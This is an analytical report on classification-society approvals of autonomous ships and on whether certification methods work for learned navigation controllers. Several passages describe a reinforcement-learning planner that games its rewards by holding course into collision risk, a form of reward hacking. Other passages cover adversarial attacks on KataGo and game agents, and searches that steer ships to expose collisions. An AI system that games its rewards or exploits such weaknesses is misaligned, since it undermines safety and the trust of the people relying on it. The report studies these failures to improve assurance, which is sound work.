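Japan has put at least two autonomous ships into commercial service through MEGURI2040, a programme that the philanthropic Nippon Foundation launched in 2020 to relieve crew shortages and reduce accidents caused by human error. The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* began service in December 2025. The container ship *Genbu* followed on 30 January 2026, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). *Genbu* is about 134 metres long, carries about 700 containers,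 and sails between Kobe and Tokyo with four stops.

ClassNK certified the ship on 26 January, and Japan's transport ministry passed it two days later. In April, ClassNK (2026) announced the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). "Nav" means navigation, "2" means conditional autonomy in which a human monitors the system, and "(All)" means every phase of the voyage from berth to berth.

The Foundation describes *Genbu* as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, and defines Level 4 as automated operation under certain conditions "without human intervention". This is compatible with ClassNK's notation if the system can steer unaided while somebody watches, but a reader who saw only "Level 4" would overestimate what ClassNK approved.

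Satoru Kuwahara, the project director, is more cautious in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), from NYK, a Japanese shipping company with a central role in the programme. He says the system can run without people on board when conditions permit, but that its designers did not intend it to run hands-off all year. People step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes less stable. He summarises the concept as an unmanned bridge on a ship that still carries a crew. One aim is to cut the number of watchkeepers on a typical coastal cargo ship from six to three.

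The ministry inspects such ships twice. The first inspection covers the design, before anyone installs the equipment, and a ship that passes may sail only with people involved in every task of the autonomous system. After the second inspection, the ship may sail with its ordinary crew and no developers on board. The ferry passed the first inspection in July 2025 and the second in December. Inspecting in two stages is a sensible way to collect evidence while experts on board can still intervene.

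Very little of that evidence is public. NYK mentions checks that the ferry's sensors and route planners worked properly in the crowded Seto Inland Sea. ClassNK reports that it examined *Genbu*'s system against its guidelines and found it compliant. Neither says how many encounters with other ships there were, how close the ships came, or how often the crew took over. ClassNK says the notation lets the owner demonstrate the technology's reliability to others, but without such figures, those others have to rely on ClassNK's judgment.

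It is also unclear which parts of *Genbu*'s system are learned. NYK describes a MEGURI2040 system for a car carrier that combines AI image recognition with automatic radar analysis, so *Genbu* may well have a learned detector too. The programme also planned to use Advanced Routing Simulation and Planning, the route-planning software that ClassNK qualified in 2025, on a container ship and an island ferry. Sea and Job reports that ClassNK considers the software as safe as technology designed under existing rules. The announcement gives no details of how ClassNK measured this, or whether the developers wrote the planner by hand or trained it.

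### HiNAS Control

HiNAS Control, made by Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, detects nearby vessels, assesses collision risk, and adjusts the ship's course and speed. DNV issued a design verification report in 2023, using its guideline for autonomous ships, DNV-CG-0264. A type approval design certificate followed in June 2025, and by April 2026 the system had full type approval.

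Avikus calls this the first such approval for a mass-produced system that works on many types of ship. The company says shipyards can now install it without additional verification, and reports more than 500 orders. A mistake in DNV's assessment could therefore affect hundreds of ships, whereas ClassNK's notation covers only *Genbu*.

DNV's approval does not extend to full autonomy. According to Avikus (2025), the design certificate covers decision support, collision avoidance and navigation functions under the 2021 edition of the guideline. DNV's regional manager described it as a step towards a notation with decision support as the mode of operation, in which software assists an officer on the bridge. Avikus' FAQ, *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, says that a certified officer must always be present and can override the system.

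The system appears to use a learned detector that feeds a hand-written planner. Avikus' brochure *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* describes deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) for detecting ships in a companion product, HiNAS Navigation. For collision avoidance, the brochure describes algorithms that incorporate experienced captains' know-how and follow the COLREGs, but a sales brochure is weak evidence about software design. Both DNV and Avikus call the whole system "AI", so a buyer cannot tell from the label which parts are learned.

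For the type approval, DNV checked collision avoidance, alarms, the display of navigational information and control of the ship. Avikus does not report how many encounters DNV tested or how many the system handled correctly. Its announcements do not mention DNV's separate guidance on machine learning. DNV may have tested the detector thoroughly, but the public documents do not show it.

The brochure also claims that autonomous navigation was possible for 30 days with one button click a day and no human intervention. It does not describe the route or the traffic, and 30 days on an empty ocean would provide little evidence about collision avoidance.

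In October 2025, ABS gave Avikus a statement of compliance for its method of verifying fuel savings (ABS, 2025). ABS also reviewed the installation against its requirements for autonomous functions, but it did not announce a verdict on how well the system avoids collisions. Avikus gives several figures for fuel savings: 4 to 5 percent from its chief executive, 3 to 8 percent in its FAQ, and 5 to 15 percent in its brochure. A shipowner can ask why these differ, but there are no corresponding figures for collision avoidance.

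### APExS-auto and the search for unsafe commands

In March 2025, ABS (2025) announced an approval in principle for APExS-auto, a framework from the Monohakobi Technology Institute (MTI), a research company in the NYK group. MTI's director describes it as a way to manage autonomous navigation systems throughout their lives, including when their design or operation changes. PortNews' *ABS approves fully autonomous ship framework for Monohakobi Technology Institute* reports that the framework covers navigation from berth to berth. ABS had previously approved the framework's design in principle, and Bureau Veritas certified the concept design. None of these decisions permits a ship to operate, so they do not settle what a crew would do.

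ABS says the project used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An FMEA starts from the parts, whereas in STPA engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. On the small cargo ship, for example, the planner commands the rudder and an operator supervises the planner. For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. If the command is to turn to starboard for the ferry, the planner might never give it, give it with another ship close on that side, give it too late, or end the turn before the ferry is clear. The analysts then look for causes. For example, the planner could work as designed but use a ferry position that is 30 seconds old. An FMEA could easily miss this case because no part has broken.

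STPA produces a list of unsafe commands to prevent and the circumstances that could produce them. Engineers can turn the list into requirements and tests, but STPA does not estimate how often an unsafe command will occur. ABS announced that the project had applied the method successfully, but did not describe the hazards found or how the designers dealt with them. It also did not say whether any part of APExS-auto is learned.

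ABS has disclosed more about an earlier approval in principle, for collision-avoidance technology on the harbour tug *POSH Harvest* in Singapore. Its engineers reviewed the concept of operations, risk assessments and test procedures, and its surveyors watched simulations and sea trials. ABS's *Approval-in-Principle for Autonomous Tugboat* reports that the trials took place in a designated area in October 2020 and covered three situations: overtaking another ship, meeting one head-on, and crossing. This evidence is reasonable support for a concept, but three situations are far too few to show how the tug would behave in ordinary port traffic.

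### Yara Birkeland

*Yara Birkeland* is a battery-powered ship that carries fertiliser for the Norwegian company Yara on an 11-nautical-mile route that takes about an hour. It made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. In a 2024 progress report, Yara says the ship could leave the quay, cross to the other port and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched.

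Yara originally expected a two-year trial of its container ship, the *Yara Birkeland*, to end in certification of autonomous operation by the end of 2024. It later expected the trial to be nearly complete by early 2026, and blamed the delay on slow technical development and a lack of regulations. The ship still had a team on the bridge in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

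The approvals on record cover the engineer's role, not the navigator's. In 2024 DNV gave Kongsberg Maritime, the technology supplier, an approval in principle to move the chief engineer's role ashore. The engineer would monitor the power system, ballast water and deck machinery on *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges from a control centre. The master and navigator stayed on board during the tests, which DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority were to oversee. Workboat365 lists approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, permission for two vessels per operator that October, and a trial with three in February 2026.

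None of this required anyone to approve a learned navigator. Yara's 2024 report describes an AI system for situational awareness that "controls how the ship navigates", based on its own decisions about other ships, obstacles and weather. This could mean a learned controller, or a learned detector feeding a conventional planner. Tests had not begun at the time of the report.

### The ZOE man-overboard detector

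The best-documented learned component among these cases is ZOE, a system from the company Zelim that analyses video to spot people falling from a ship. It does not steer anything. Zelim trained it on a dataset with more than 9.5 million labelled objects. Lloyd's Register certified it in April 2026 to ISO 21195, an international standard for such detectors, according to *Zelim’s ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026), a Zelim press release in The Maritime Executive.

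ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020) sets requirements for tests in a controlled environment and on board a ship. The tests use a manikin of a specified size as the target. The nominal conditions are waves up to 2.5 metres, no rain or snow, and ship speeds up to 25 knots. ISO warns that performance may be worse outside these conditions, or for people of a different size, and that nobody can currently quantify the difference. A human operator must review every alert.

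ZOE ran for 90 days on the cruise ship *Ambition*, including the winter months. It detected 97 percent of the simulated falls and raised less than one false alarm a day. Zelim says both results were better than the standard requires, but not how many falls it simulated. If ZOE detected 32 out of 33, we could be 90 percent confident only that its true detection rate is at least about 89 percent, compared with about 93 percent if it detected 97 out of 100.

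A competitor, MARSS, gives more detail about its own test under the same standard. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system* reports that the system detected every one of more than 100 launches, made by day and night, from different positions and at different fall speeds. It averaged 0.45 false alarms a day, against a limit of one.

These figures are possible because success is easy to define. Testers drop a manikin over the side and check whether the system raises an alert, and they can repeat the same drop for every manufacturer. Collision avoidance is harder to standardise, and its false alarms are more dangerous because they can make a ship swerve, whereas a false alarm here only makes an officer look at a video.

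### The operating record

The announcements about *Genbu*, HiNAS Control and *Yara Birkeland* give no count of accidents, near misses or manual takeovers, so they are not evidence of a clean record. The Nippon Foundation plans to use *Genbu*'s navigational data to develop further rules, but does not promise to publish it. Avikus reports orders, which do not show how many hours the system has been in control.

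Yara comes closest to publishing a record, reporting 175 voyages and 21,826 containers by 2024, but it does not say how many of those voyages were autonomous. Even if all 175 were autonomous and free of accidents, the formula for repeated tests would support only a success rate of at least about 98.7 percent per voyage, at 90 percent confidence. A 98.7 percent success rate would mean an accident about every 76 voyages, or about twice a year at the ship's average of two and a half sailings a week. To judge the system, an assessor would also need to know how often the navigator prevented an accident.

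### Whether any approval has removed human supervision

None of the approvals described here clearly removes the need for continuous human supervision. HiNAS Control requires an officer on the bridge, *Yara Birkeland* still had its bridge team in February 2026, and a person must review ZOE's alerts.

*Genbu* is the least certain case. Its notation specifies human monitoring, and Riviera (2026) reports that the crew monitor the system and can take control. Kuwahara's concept of an unmanned bridge would let the person monitoring the system be elsewhere on the ship. ClassNK's announcement does not specify where that person must be, or whether they may look away.

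Companies are working towards longer periods without a watchkeeper on the bridge. In June 2026, ABS agreed with Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the shipowner Polaris Shipping to study an unmanned bridge for a very large ore carrier (ABS, 2026). The bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean, and Polaris would measure how long real crews take to respond. The agreement covers a concept study, so ABS has not approved anything yet. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) reports that the SEAMLESS research project demonstrated an autonomous voyage in June 2026, but remote operators monitored it.

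Moving people ashore can weaken supervision, because an engineer who watches three ships has less attention for each. Kongsberg addresses this with a combined view of all three ships and a "high attention mode" that the engineer switches on manually for a ship that needs help. This works only if the engineer notices in time which ship needs it.

### Whether any society has approved a learned controller

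There is no confirmed case of a classification society approving a learned controller. HiNAS Control probably has a learned detector and a hand-written planner. ZOE only raises alerts. The announcements do not explain how the developers built the other planners.

ClassNK has qualified a second planner, Samsung Heavy Industries' SAS-IBS, which assesses collision risk and creates a safe path. India Shipping News' *ClassNK issues Technology Qualification (TQ) for 'SAS-IBS' developed by Samsung Heavy Industries* lists the same review steps as for the first planner, but no results. In 2023, ClassNK also gave an approval in principle to a system that suggests up to two avoidance routes to the operator (ClassNK, 2023). Either product could contain a trained planner or a conventional program that searches for the best route under fixed rules. ClassNK could make its statements much more useful by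 disclosing which.

Developers have good reasons to keep using hand-written planners for now. These are easier to compare with the COLREGs, and developers can correct one rule without retraining the whole planner. But this means the approvals so far provide no public test of whether technology qualification works for a learned controller.

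## Where does the method break down when the controller is learned?

There is no public test to study, so the best substitute is to take a hypothetical controller through the procedure. Suppose the developer of the small cargo ship replaces its hand-written planner with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives the positions, courses and speeds of nearby ships and chooses the cargo ship's course and speed. The developer freezes the weights and asks a society to qualify the planner under DNV-RP-A203.

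In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained a similar planner in simulation. The ship had to reach a goal on the open sea with one other vessel present. The network received eleven numbers describing the ship's motion, the other vessel and the goal, and it controlled the ship's acceleration and turning. It earned rewards for progress and arrival, and penalties for breaking traffic rules or coming too close to the other vessel. The team tuned the training settings over 90 runs and then trained ten copies from different random starts, so the figures below are averages over ten networks.

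### The qualification basis

Much of the qualification basis is no harder to write for a learned controller than for a valve. The developer can state the ship's speed range, the waters, the traffic density and the years of service. The central requirement, to avoid collisions in accordance with the COLREGs, is harder to write.

The COLREGs require action "in ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship", and they let a ship depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) points out that the rules were written for people and that terms such as "safe distance" have no numerical definition. An officer uses judgement to apply these rules, but a training reward or a pass mark has to be defined in figures.

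Müller and colleagues adapted an existing set of figures for the ship that has to give way:

if an encounter lasts 60 s, then (turn by at least 20° within the next 75 s) and (be off the collision course within 150 s)

They expressed this in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. A computer can then check every simulated voyage and calculate how close the ship came to breaking the rule. This is an improvement on "good seamanship", but the thresholds are partly arbitrary. A ship fails if it turns 19 degrees in good time, yet passes if it turns 20 degrees towards shallow water. The rules in the experiment also leave out the duties of the ship that should hold its course.

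A third ship makes the problem worse. The cargo ship might have to hold its course because one vessel is overtaking it, and at the same time give way to a ferry crossing from starboard. Müller and colleagues kept to two ships because, with more, it is easy to construct situations in which a ship must break at least one rule. The programmer of a hand-written planner has to choose what the ship does in such a conflict, and an assessor can read that choice, whereas nobody chose what a trained network does.

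The developer can therefore write a testable basis for encounters between two ships. For busier waters, the developer and the society would first have to agree on which rule takes priority, or exclude such traffic from the design domain.

### The novelty assessment

Rating the novelty of each element still works for the radar, the computer and the link to the rudder, but not inside the network. The planner in the experiment consists of two ordinary layers of 128 units and a standard memory layer, trained with a widely used algorithm. An engineer could call each of these parts proven, but the ship's behaviour comes from the values of all the weights together, and no subset of them handles ferries.

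DNV's table would put the planner in category 3 if the team called it proven technology in a new application, and in category 4 if the team called it new. Either rating correctly indicates that the planner needs close study, but a single rating for the whole planner doesn't show which parts to study.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers a more useful way to sort learned components. It classifies them by whether adequate methods exist for assuring the technology, rather than by how much experience people have with it. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) explains that engineers can assure class 1 technology, such as a fixed rule-based program, under existing safety standards. Class 2 technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. The usual example is a trained perception module. For class 3 technology,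 nobody can yet identify sufficient methods. A learned planner belongs in class 2 only if the methods discussed below are good enough.

### Failure modes with nothing broken

The threat assessment depends on a standard definition of failure, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) takes from a reliability textbook: a failure occurs when an item is no longer able to perform a required function. A jammed rudder fits this definition. But a planner may turn across a ferry's bow with its weights unchanged and its computer working, because it was never able to handle that encounter. This does not fit the definition, since the planner has not lost an ability it once had.

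Self-driving taxis have already responded wrongly in conditions they were supposed to handle. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents in San Francisco in 2022. In June, more than half a dozen taxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours. In September, one stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but stopping was the wrong response in both places.

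The simulated ship had a more dangerous fault. In many of the encounters where it broke the rules, it attempted no manoeuvre and carried on towards its goal at the risk of a collision. The rewards probably explain this. The network gained points for arriving and lost them for breaking a rule, so holding course could score higher whenever it predicted that it would avoid the penalty. This is milder than reward hacking in the strict sense, because the developers did want the ship to make progress but had not found the right balance between the rewards. A society that asked them to justify each reward separately, as Bureau Veritas requires, would probably have found nothing wrong.

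Some of the threat assessment still applies to a learned controller. An FMEA still covers the sensors, the power supply and the data links, and STPA still produces a list of unsafe commands, such as a late turn. But DNV's procedure also requires a cause and a likelihood for each failure mode. For a late turn by a learned planner, the cause may be the training as a whole, and the team has no physical theory for estimating the likelihood.

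Fault injection also carries over, provided the testers choose the faults well. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes experiments in which an adversary removed some of the actions available to trained game-playing agents. In a family of simplified poker games, removing chosen actions was 2.2 times as effective as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. Poker is very different from navigation, but a ship can also lose an option, for example when shallow water rules out a turn to starboard. Testers who block options at random may miss the most harmful cases.

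### Testing between the points

An engineer who has tested a valve body at 100 and 200 bar can be confident about how it will behave at 150, but the experiment on the learned planner gives little reason for similar confidence. Müller and colleagues first tested the planner in 10,000 random scenarios, with the other ship wandering slightly off a straight course. When a give-way rule applied, the planner obeyed it 78.3 percent of the time. In another 10,000 scenarios, taken from a search for violations, that figure fell to 35.9 percent.

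The search starts with a random arrangement of the two ships. A program proposes a series of movements for the other ship, simulates the encounter, and calculates the margin by which the planner kept the rule. It then adjusts the movements to reduce that margin, and repeats this up to 320 times or until the planner breaks the rule. The other ship also has to obey the rules, so the program cannot succeed by ramming. Both tests drew starting positions from the same ranges, so the drop came largely from how the other ship moved. A tester who sampled only starting positions would not have varied those movements.

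Neither figure is a failure rate for real traffic, because the first depends on the random scenarios and the second comes from a set that deliberately over-represents hard ones. The team had also run the search against other networks, so a search aimed at this planner might have produced a failure rate above 35.9 percent.

Societies could use such searches without seeing a network's weights. Sitorus and colleagues, one of whom works for DNV, treated a collision-avoidance system as a black box. The system was apparently a conventional program, but the method would be the same for a learned one. They trained a network to cause collisions by steering two other ships, each of which could change course at up to five points by no more than 30 degrees at a time. The network caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases. Because it was steering the ships to collide, this rate too is a poor guide to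 how often collisions would happen in ordinary traffic.

Their results also show how a search can mislead an assessor. In one traffic case, two of the three training algorithms found no collision, while the third found one by having a slower ship cut across and turn sharply. A society that had used only one of the first two would have recorded a pass. The team also changed the system under test so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The collisions caused by the original search fell from 68 to 19, but after the team retrained the search on both versions, it caused 55. Much of the apparent safety improvement was therefore due to a search that no longer suited the system.

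### What a compliance score counts

The performance assessment's arithmetic is as simple for a learned controller as for hardware, but the score must be interpreted carefully. The planner that obeyed the rules in 78.3 percent of the encounters where a rule applied had an overall compliance score of 95.7 percent.

The higher figure includes scenarios in which no give-way rule applied, which made up 79 percent of the random test and all counted as compliant. A rough calculation gives 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.783 = 0.954, close to the reported average. If the basis required "95 percent compliance with the COLREGs", the planner would pass while breaking more than one in five of the rules that applied to it. A planner could score 100 percent by staying out of every encounter. The society should therefore also require the lower figure and the number of encounters it is based on.

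### Retraining on the failures

A developer whose valve body fails a test might thicken the wall and test it again. For a network, the obvious remedy is to train it on the cases it failed. Müller and colleagues did this throughout training, using three search methods.

| Result | Ordinary training | Training on searched-for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rule, random scenarios | 78.3% | 89–90% |
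| Obeyed the rule, searched-for scenarios | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Overall compliance score, random scenarios | 95.7% | 96–97% |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75.1% | 44–47% |

The new planners followed the rule substantially better, although the overall compliance score hardly shows it. But they still broke it in more than a quarter of the hard encounters, and that test probably overstates their compliance, since the scenarios came from their own training runs. They also reached the goal much less often, less than half the time. A shipowner would be unlikely to accept that, so the developer would have to adjust the rewards again and repeat the tests.

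Go-playing programs show how long this cycle can last. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of stones that form a ring. A human expert then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

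*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first was to train it on positions from the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but after the researchers trained the attacker further, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence, it won 92 percent of its games. The second defence was nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, after which a new variant of the attack still won 90 percent of the time. The third was a different type of network, which had the same weakness. A stronger version of KataGo from May 2024 lost 56 percent of its games to another variant, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

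Most of the successful attacks were small variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the differences subtle and can defend against each variant about equally well, but what the network learned from one variant did not carry over smoothly to the next. This is the clearest evidence here against assuming that a result at one tested point holds at neighbouring points.

The win rates have no direct equivalent at sea, because other vessels do not train to defeat a particular ship. In other respects Go should be the easier problem, since the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes who won. If a developer reports that retraining has removed a fault from a planner, the society should search for faults again before accepting the claim.

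### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a given range, including inputs that no test has tried. For the planner, the property might be that it never commands a turn to port while a ferry is close on the starboard bow.

Many tools do this by calculating bounds. Suppose a tiny network takes a distance d between 1 and 3 miles. One unit calculates max(0, d − 2), another calculates max(0, 2 − d), and the output is their sum. Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the tool adds the two maximums and gets an upper bound of 2. If the developer needs the output to stay below 1.5, the proof fails. The tool then splits the range at 2 miles. In each half, one of the units is always 0, so the output is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. A large network may need an enormous number of such splits.

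The examples below give a good idea of the scale these tools can handle. They come from an annual competition, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Task of the network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that simple control tasks stay safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety in every state within set bounds |
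| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the advice |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The answer stays the same if the camera moves, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | The answer stays the same after small changes to the pixels of given images |

The aircraft networks are the closest to the cargo ship's planner. When researchers first checked them, a single property could take days, whereas the competition allows about two minutes. By a rough count, the experimental ship planner has 150,000 parameters, more than ten times the number in an aircraft network. It also has a memory, so its output depends on earlier inputs. It may be feasible to prove some properties of its individual decisions, at least over limited ranges. A network that worked directly from camera images would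 be much harder to verify, because a ship's camera moves by metres and no list of pixel changes describes every possible ferry.

A society would also need to know what happens over a whole encounter. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof that a spacecraft controlled by a small network, moving in two dimensions, always docks with another craft and never arrives too fast, from any starting point within a set region. The report calls this state of the art, but adds that it shows current methods are limited to few inputs and actions and fairly simple motion. A proof for the cargo ship would also need an assumption about how the ferry moves, and if it assumed that the ferry holds its course, it would not cover a ferry that turns.

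Even a correct proof applies only to a particular calculation. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding differences between computers could change a network's output enough to turn a violation into a pass. The developer would therefore have to leave a margin in the proof or check the computer that the ship carries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tightened the competition's rules on this point but still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

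Verification also cannot make up for an incomplete specification. A tool could prove that the planner always turns 20 degrees within 75 seconds, but the turn might still be poor seamanship.

### Uncertainty estimates and explanations

If nobody can prove that a network's outputs are correct, the network might at least be built to flag uncertain ones. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* with a network that sorts images into seven classes, including buoys, kayaks and sailing boats. An ordinary version correctly classified 97.58 percent of familiar kinds of images. But such networks tend to be overconfident, so their confidence scores are a poor warning of possible errors.

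The researchers ran the network several times on each image, switching off a random tenth of its units each time, and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. They combined this with a score for how much the image differed from the training data. On the ship images, the method improved a standard measure of false positives by 44.2 percent over the ordinary network.

This is useful, but the test was easier than the problem at sea. The unfamiliar images came from general collections of textures, house numbers and scenes, which look nothing like ships. A small wooden fishing boat at dusk looks much more like the training images. False alarms are also a problem. The standard measure sets the threshold so that 95 percent of one group of images passes. A ship's detector that accepted 95 percent of familiar images and checked one image a second would raise about three false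 alarms a minute, unless the designers combined results over time.

Uncertainty about images also does not show whether a manoeuvre is right. KataGo has complete information about the board and still misjudges the ring. A planner with perfect radar data could likewise choose the wrong turn.

Explanations might help an assessor find such errors. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships, recommend displays that trace a decision to the relevant COLREGs rule. An operator who sees "crossing, give way" beside a planned turn to port would know something is wrong. But a label can name the correct rule even if the network turned for another reason, so the display is weaker evidence of how the network will act in the next encounter.

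Interpretability researchers instead examine a network's internal calculations. The researchers who developed the original Go attack, for example, compared KataGo's internal activity on ring-shaped and other groups. People now understand the weakness well enough to exploit it by hand, yet the defences tested in 2024 did not remove it. Interpretability is therefore more promising for helping a society decide what to test than for justifying less testing.

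### The comparison with licensed officers

States license a ship's officer after training, time at sea and examinations, without a failure mode analysis, even though the officer will meet situations that no examiner tested. A developer could fairly ask for a learned controller to be approved in the same way.

The argument has some force, because licensed officers often make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that breaches of the rules were the largest factor in 513 collisions, and they cite estimates that human error accounts for 89 to 96 percent of collisions. These figures leave out the collisions that officers prevent, but they show that a licence does not guarantee compliance. A learned planner could make mistakes and still be as safe as the officer it replaces.

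An examination works, however, because examiners know a good deal about people. Their long experience with officers supports the inference that one who can explain the crossing rule and apply it to a cargo ship will almost certainly recognise a ferry in the same position. Nobody has comparable experience with learned planners. The Go program KataGo is a reason for caution, because it would pass any examination of playing strength yet loses to a trick that Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach a novice to resist. Every ship with the same frozen planner would also misjudge the same kinds of crossing, whereas officers differ from one another.

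Comparing the planner with human officers could still supply part of the missing specification. Thieme and colleagues note that autonomous cars have too little accident history for a fair statistical comparison, and that regulators can compare behaviour instead. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping contains a model of a careful human driver for this purpose. A similar model of a careful officer would give societies a standard for deciding when a planner has turned too late. To build one, researchers would need to record many officers handling the same encounters, including encounters between three or more ships, where the rules can conflict.

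## How much testing would be enough, and can simulation supply it?

Comparing the planner with careful officers could show how well it handles selected encounters, but IMO's basic criterion, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", covers everything that happens to the ship in service. To check with data whether a new ship meets that criterion, an assessor has to know how often conventional ships have accidents and how long the new ship must sail before its own accident record can be meaningfully compared with theirs.

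### How often conventional ships collide

Accident statistics usually count events per ship-year, which is one ship in service for one year. If 1,000 ships have five collisions in a year, the rate is 0.005 per ship-year. *Review of statistical data on ship accidents* (Bužančić Primorac and Parunov, 2016) compares published rates, mostly for oil tankers. Aframax tankers, a mid-sized class, had 0.0044 collisions and 0.0036 groundings per ship-year between 1990 and 2003.

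Other studies in the review put the rate of tanker collisions between 0.0012 and 0.0103. Much of this ninefold range comes from differences in what counts as a collision. The lowest figure counts only accidents that breached the hull, though it also includes ships that struck fixed or floating objects. A developer who counted only hull breaches on the new ship and compared the result with 0.0103 would make the ship look much safer than it was.

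The target also depends on which years the baseline covers, and an older baseline sets an easier one because accident rates have fallen. Serious accidents and total losses of tankers fell from about 0.02 per ship-year before 1990 to about 0.008 afterwards. *Statistical Analysis of Accidents and Review of Safety Level of Passenger Ships* (Eliopoulou, Alissafaki and Papanikolaou, 2023) reports a considerable fall for passenger ships as well. The figure can also change from one year to the next. Allianz, an insurer, counted 3,353 incidents worldwide in 2024 and 2,818 in 2025, according to Maritime Professional (2026).

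Accident rates also vary with ship type and age. Greek cargo ships ran aground about twice as often as Greek tankers between 1995 and 2005, at 0.0143 groundings per ship-year against 0.0069. General cargo ships often work short routes in crowded coastal waters, as the small cargo ship would. Among large tankers, ships less than five years old had the most navigational accidents, which researchers linked to crew training and unfamiliar equipment. An autonomous ship will also be new and full of unfamiliar equipment, so its owner could argue for comparing it with young ships, which would be a more lenient standard.

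Accident records are incomplete. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) gives an average of 131 casualties and incidents a year per 1,000 ships under European flags, including crew members slipping on deck. Minor incidents should outnumber casualties, but they made up only 15.5 percent of the reports, so crews and companies probably leave many unreported. An autonomous ship that logs everything would therefore look worse than conventional ships on minor events. Serious collisions are a fairer comparison because they are harder to overlook.

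Even with a reliable collision rate, people could disagree about what "safe" means. A ship with nobody on board puts fewer lives at risk, so it could collide more often than a conventional ship and still kill fewer people, but the crews of other ships would face a higher risk of being hit. The developer and the flag administration therefore need to agree on the ship type, waters and years to use for comparison, and on what counts as an accident, before anyone collects data. Similar ships on the same coast would be the closest match, but at a rate of 0.005 collisions per ship per year, 50 of them would have only two or three collisions in ten years, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

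### RBAT: counting safeguards instead of failures

DNV engineers working for EMSA have developed a way to assess autonomous ships without estimating how often their software fails. EMSA commissioned it because flag states could interpret the existing approval process differently, leading to different levels of safety. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 19 steps. The European Union's 2023 draft *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed RBAT to IMO as a way to assess safety levels and equivalence.

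The analysts start with a function, such as choosing the ship's course, and list what could go wrong, such as a late turn, much as in STPA. They rate three other things instead of estimating how likely each problem is, because Kvinnesland and colleagues consider such probabilities too hard to determine for faults in design or software.

One factor is exposure, meaning how often the ship is in a situation where the mistake could cause an accident. For example, a missed turn is harmless on an empty sea. Exposure is high if other ships are close by for more than 10 percent of a phase of the voyage, and low if they are close by for less than 1 percent. Another factor is the severity of the worst credible outcome, after allowing for restrictions such as a speed limit in harbour. The analysts then count the independent safeguards that could prevent the accident regardless of what caused the mistake.

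Suppose the cargo ship's planner fails to turn for the ferry. A separate radar system could detect the danger and stop the ship, and an operator ashore could see the ferry on camera and do the same. Together with the planner's own fault detection, these two safeguards are rated "high" for effectiveness. If the operator responds only to alarms, the second safeguard doesn't work against a mistake that raises none, and the rating drops to "medium". If both safeguards depend on the same detector, the analysts may count only one. A table then combines the three ratings into a low, medium or high risk.

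This suits a learned planner well, because the analysts assume that it will sometimes be wrong and ask what would happen next. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rating of safeguards ashore also takes operators' workload and response times into account.

A count of safeguards does not measure how well they work. If two independent safeguards each catch 90 percent of mistakes, one mistake in 100 gets past both. If each catches 99 percent, one in 10,000 does. RBAT gives both pairs the same rating by default. Analysts may claim more credit for a safeguard with a proven record, but they have to find the evidence and make the argument themselves.

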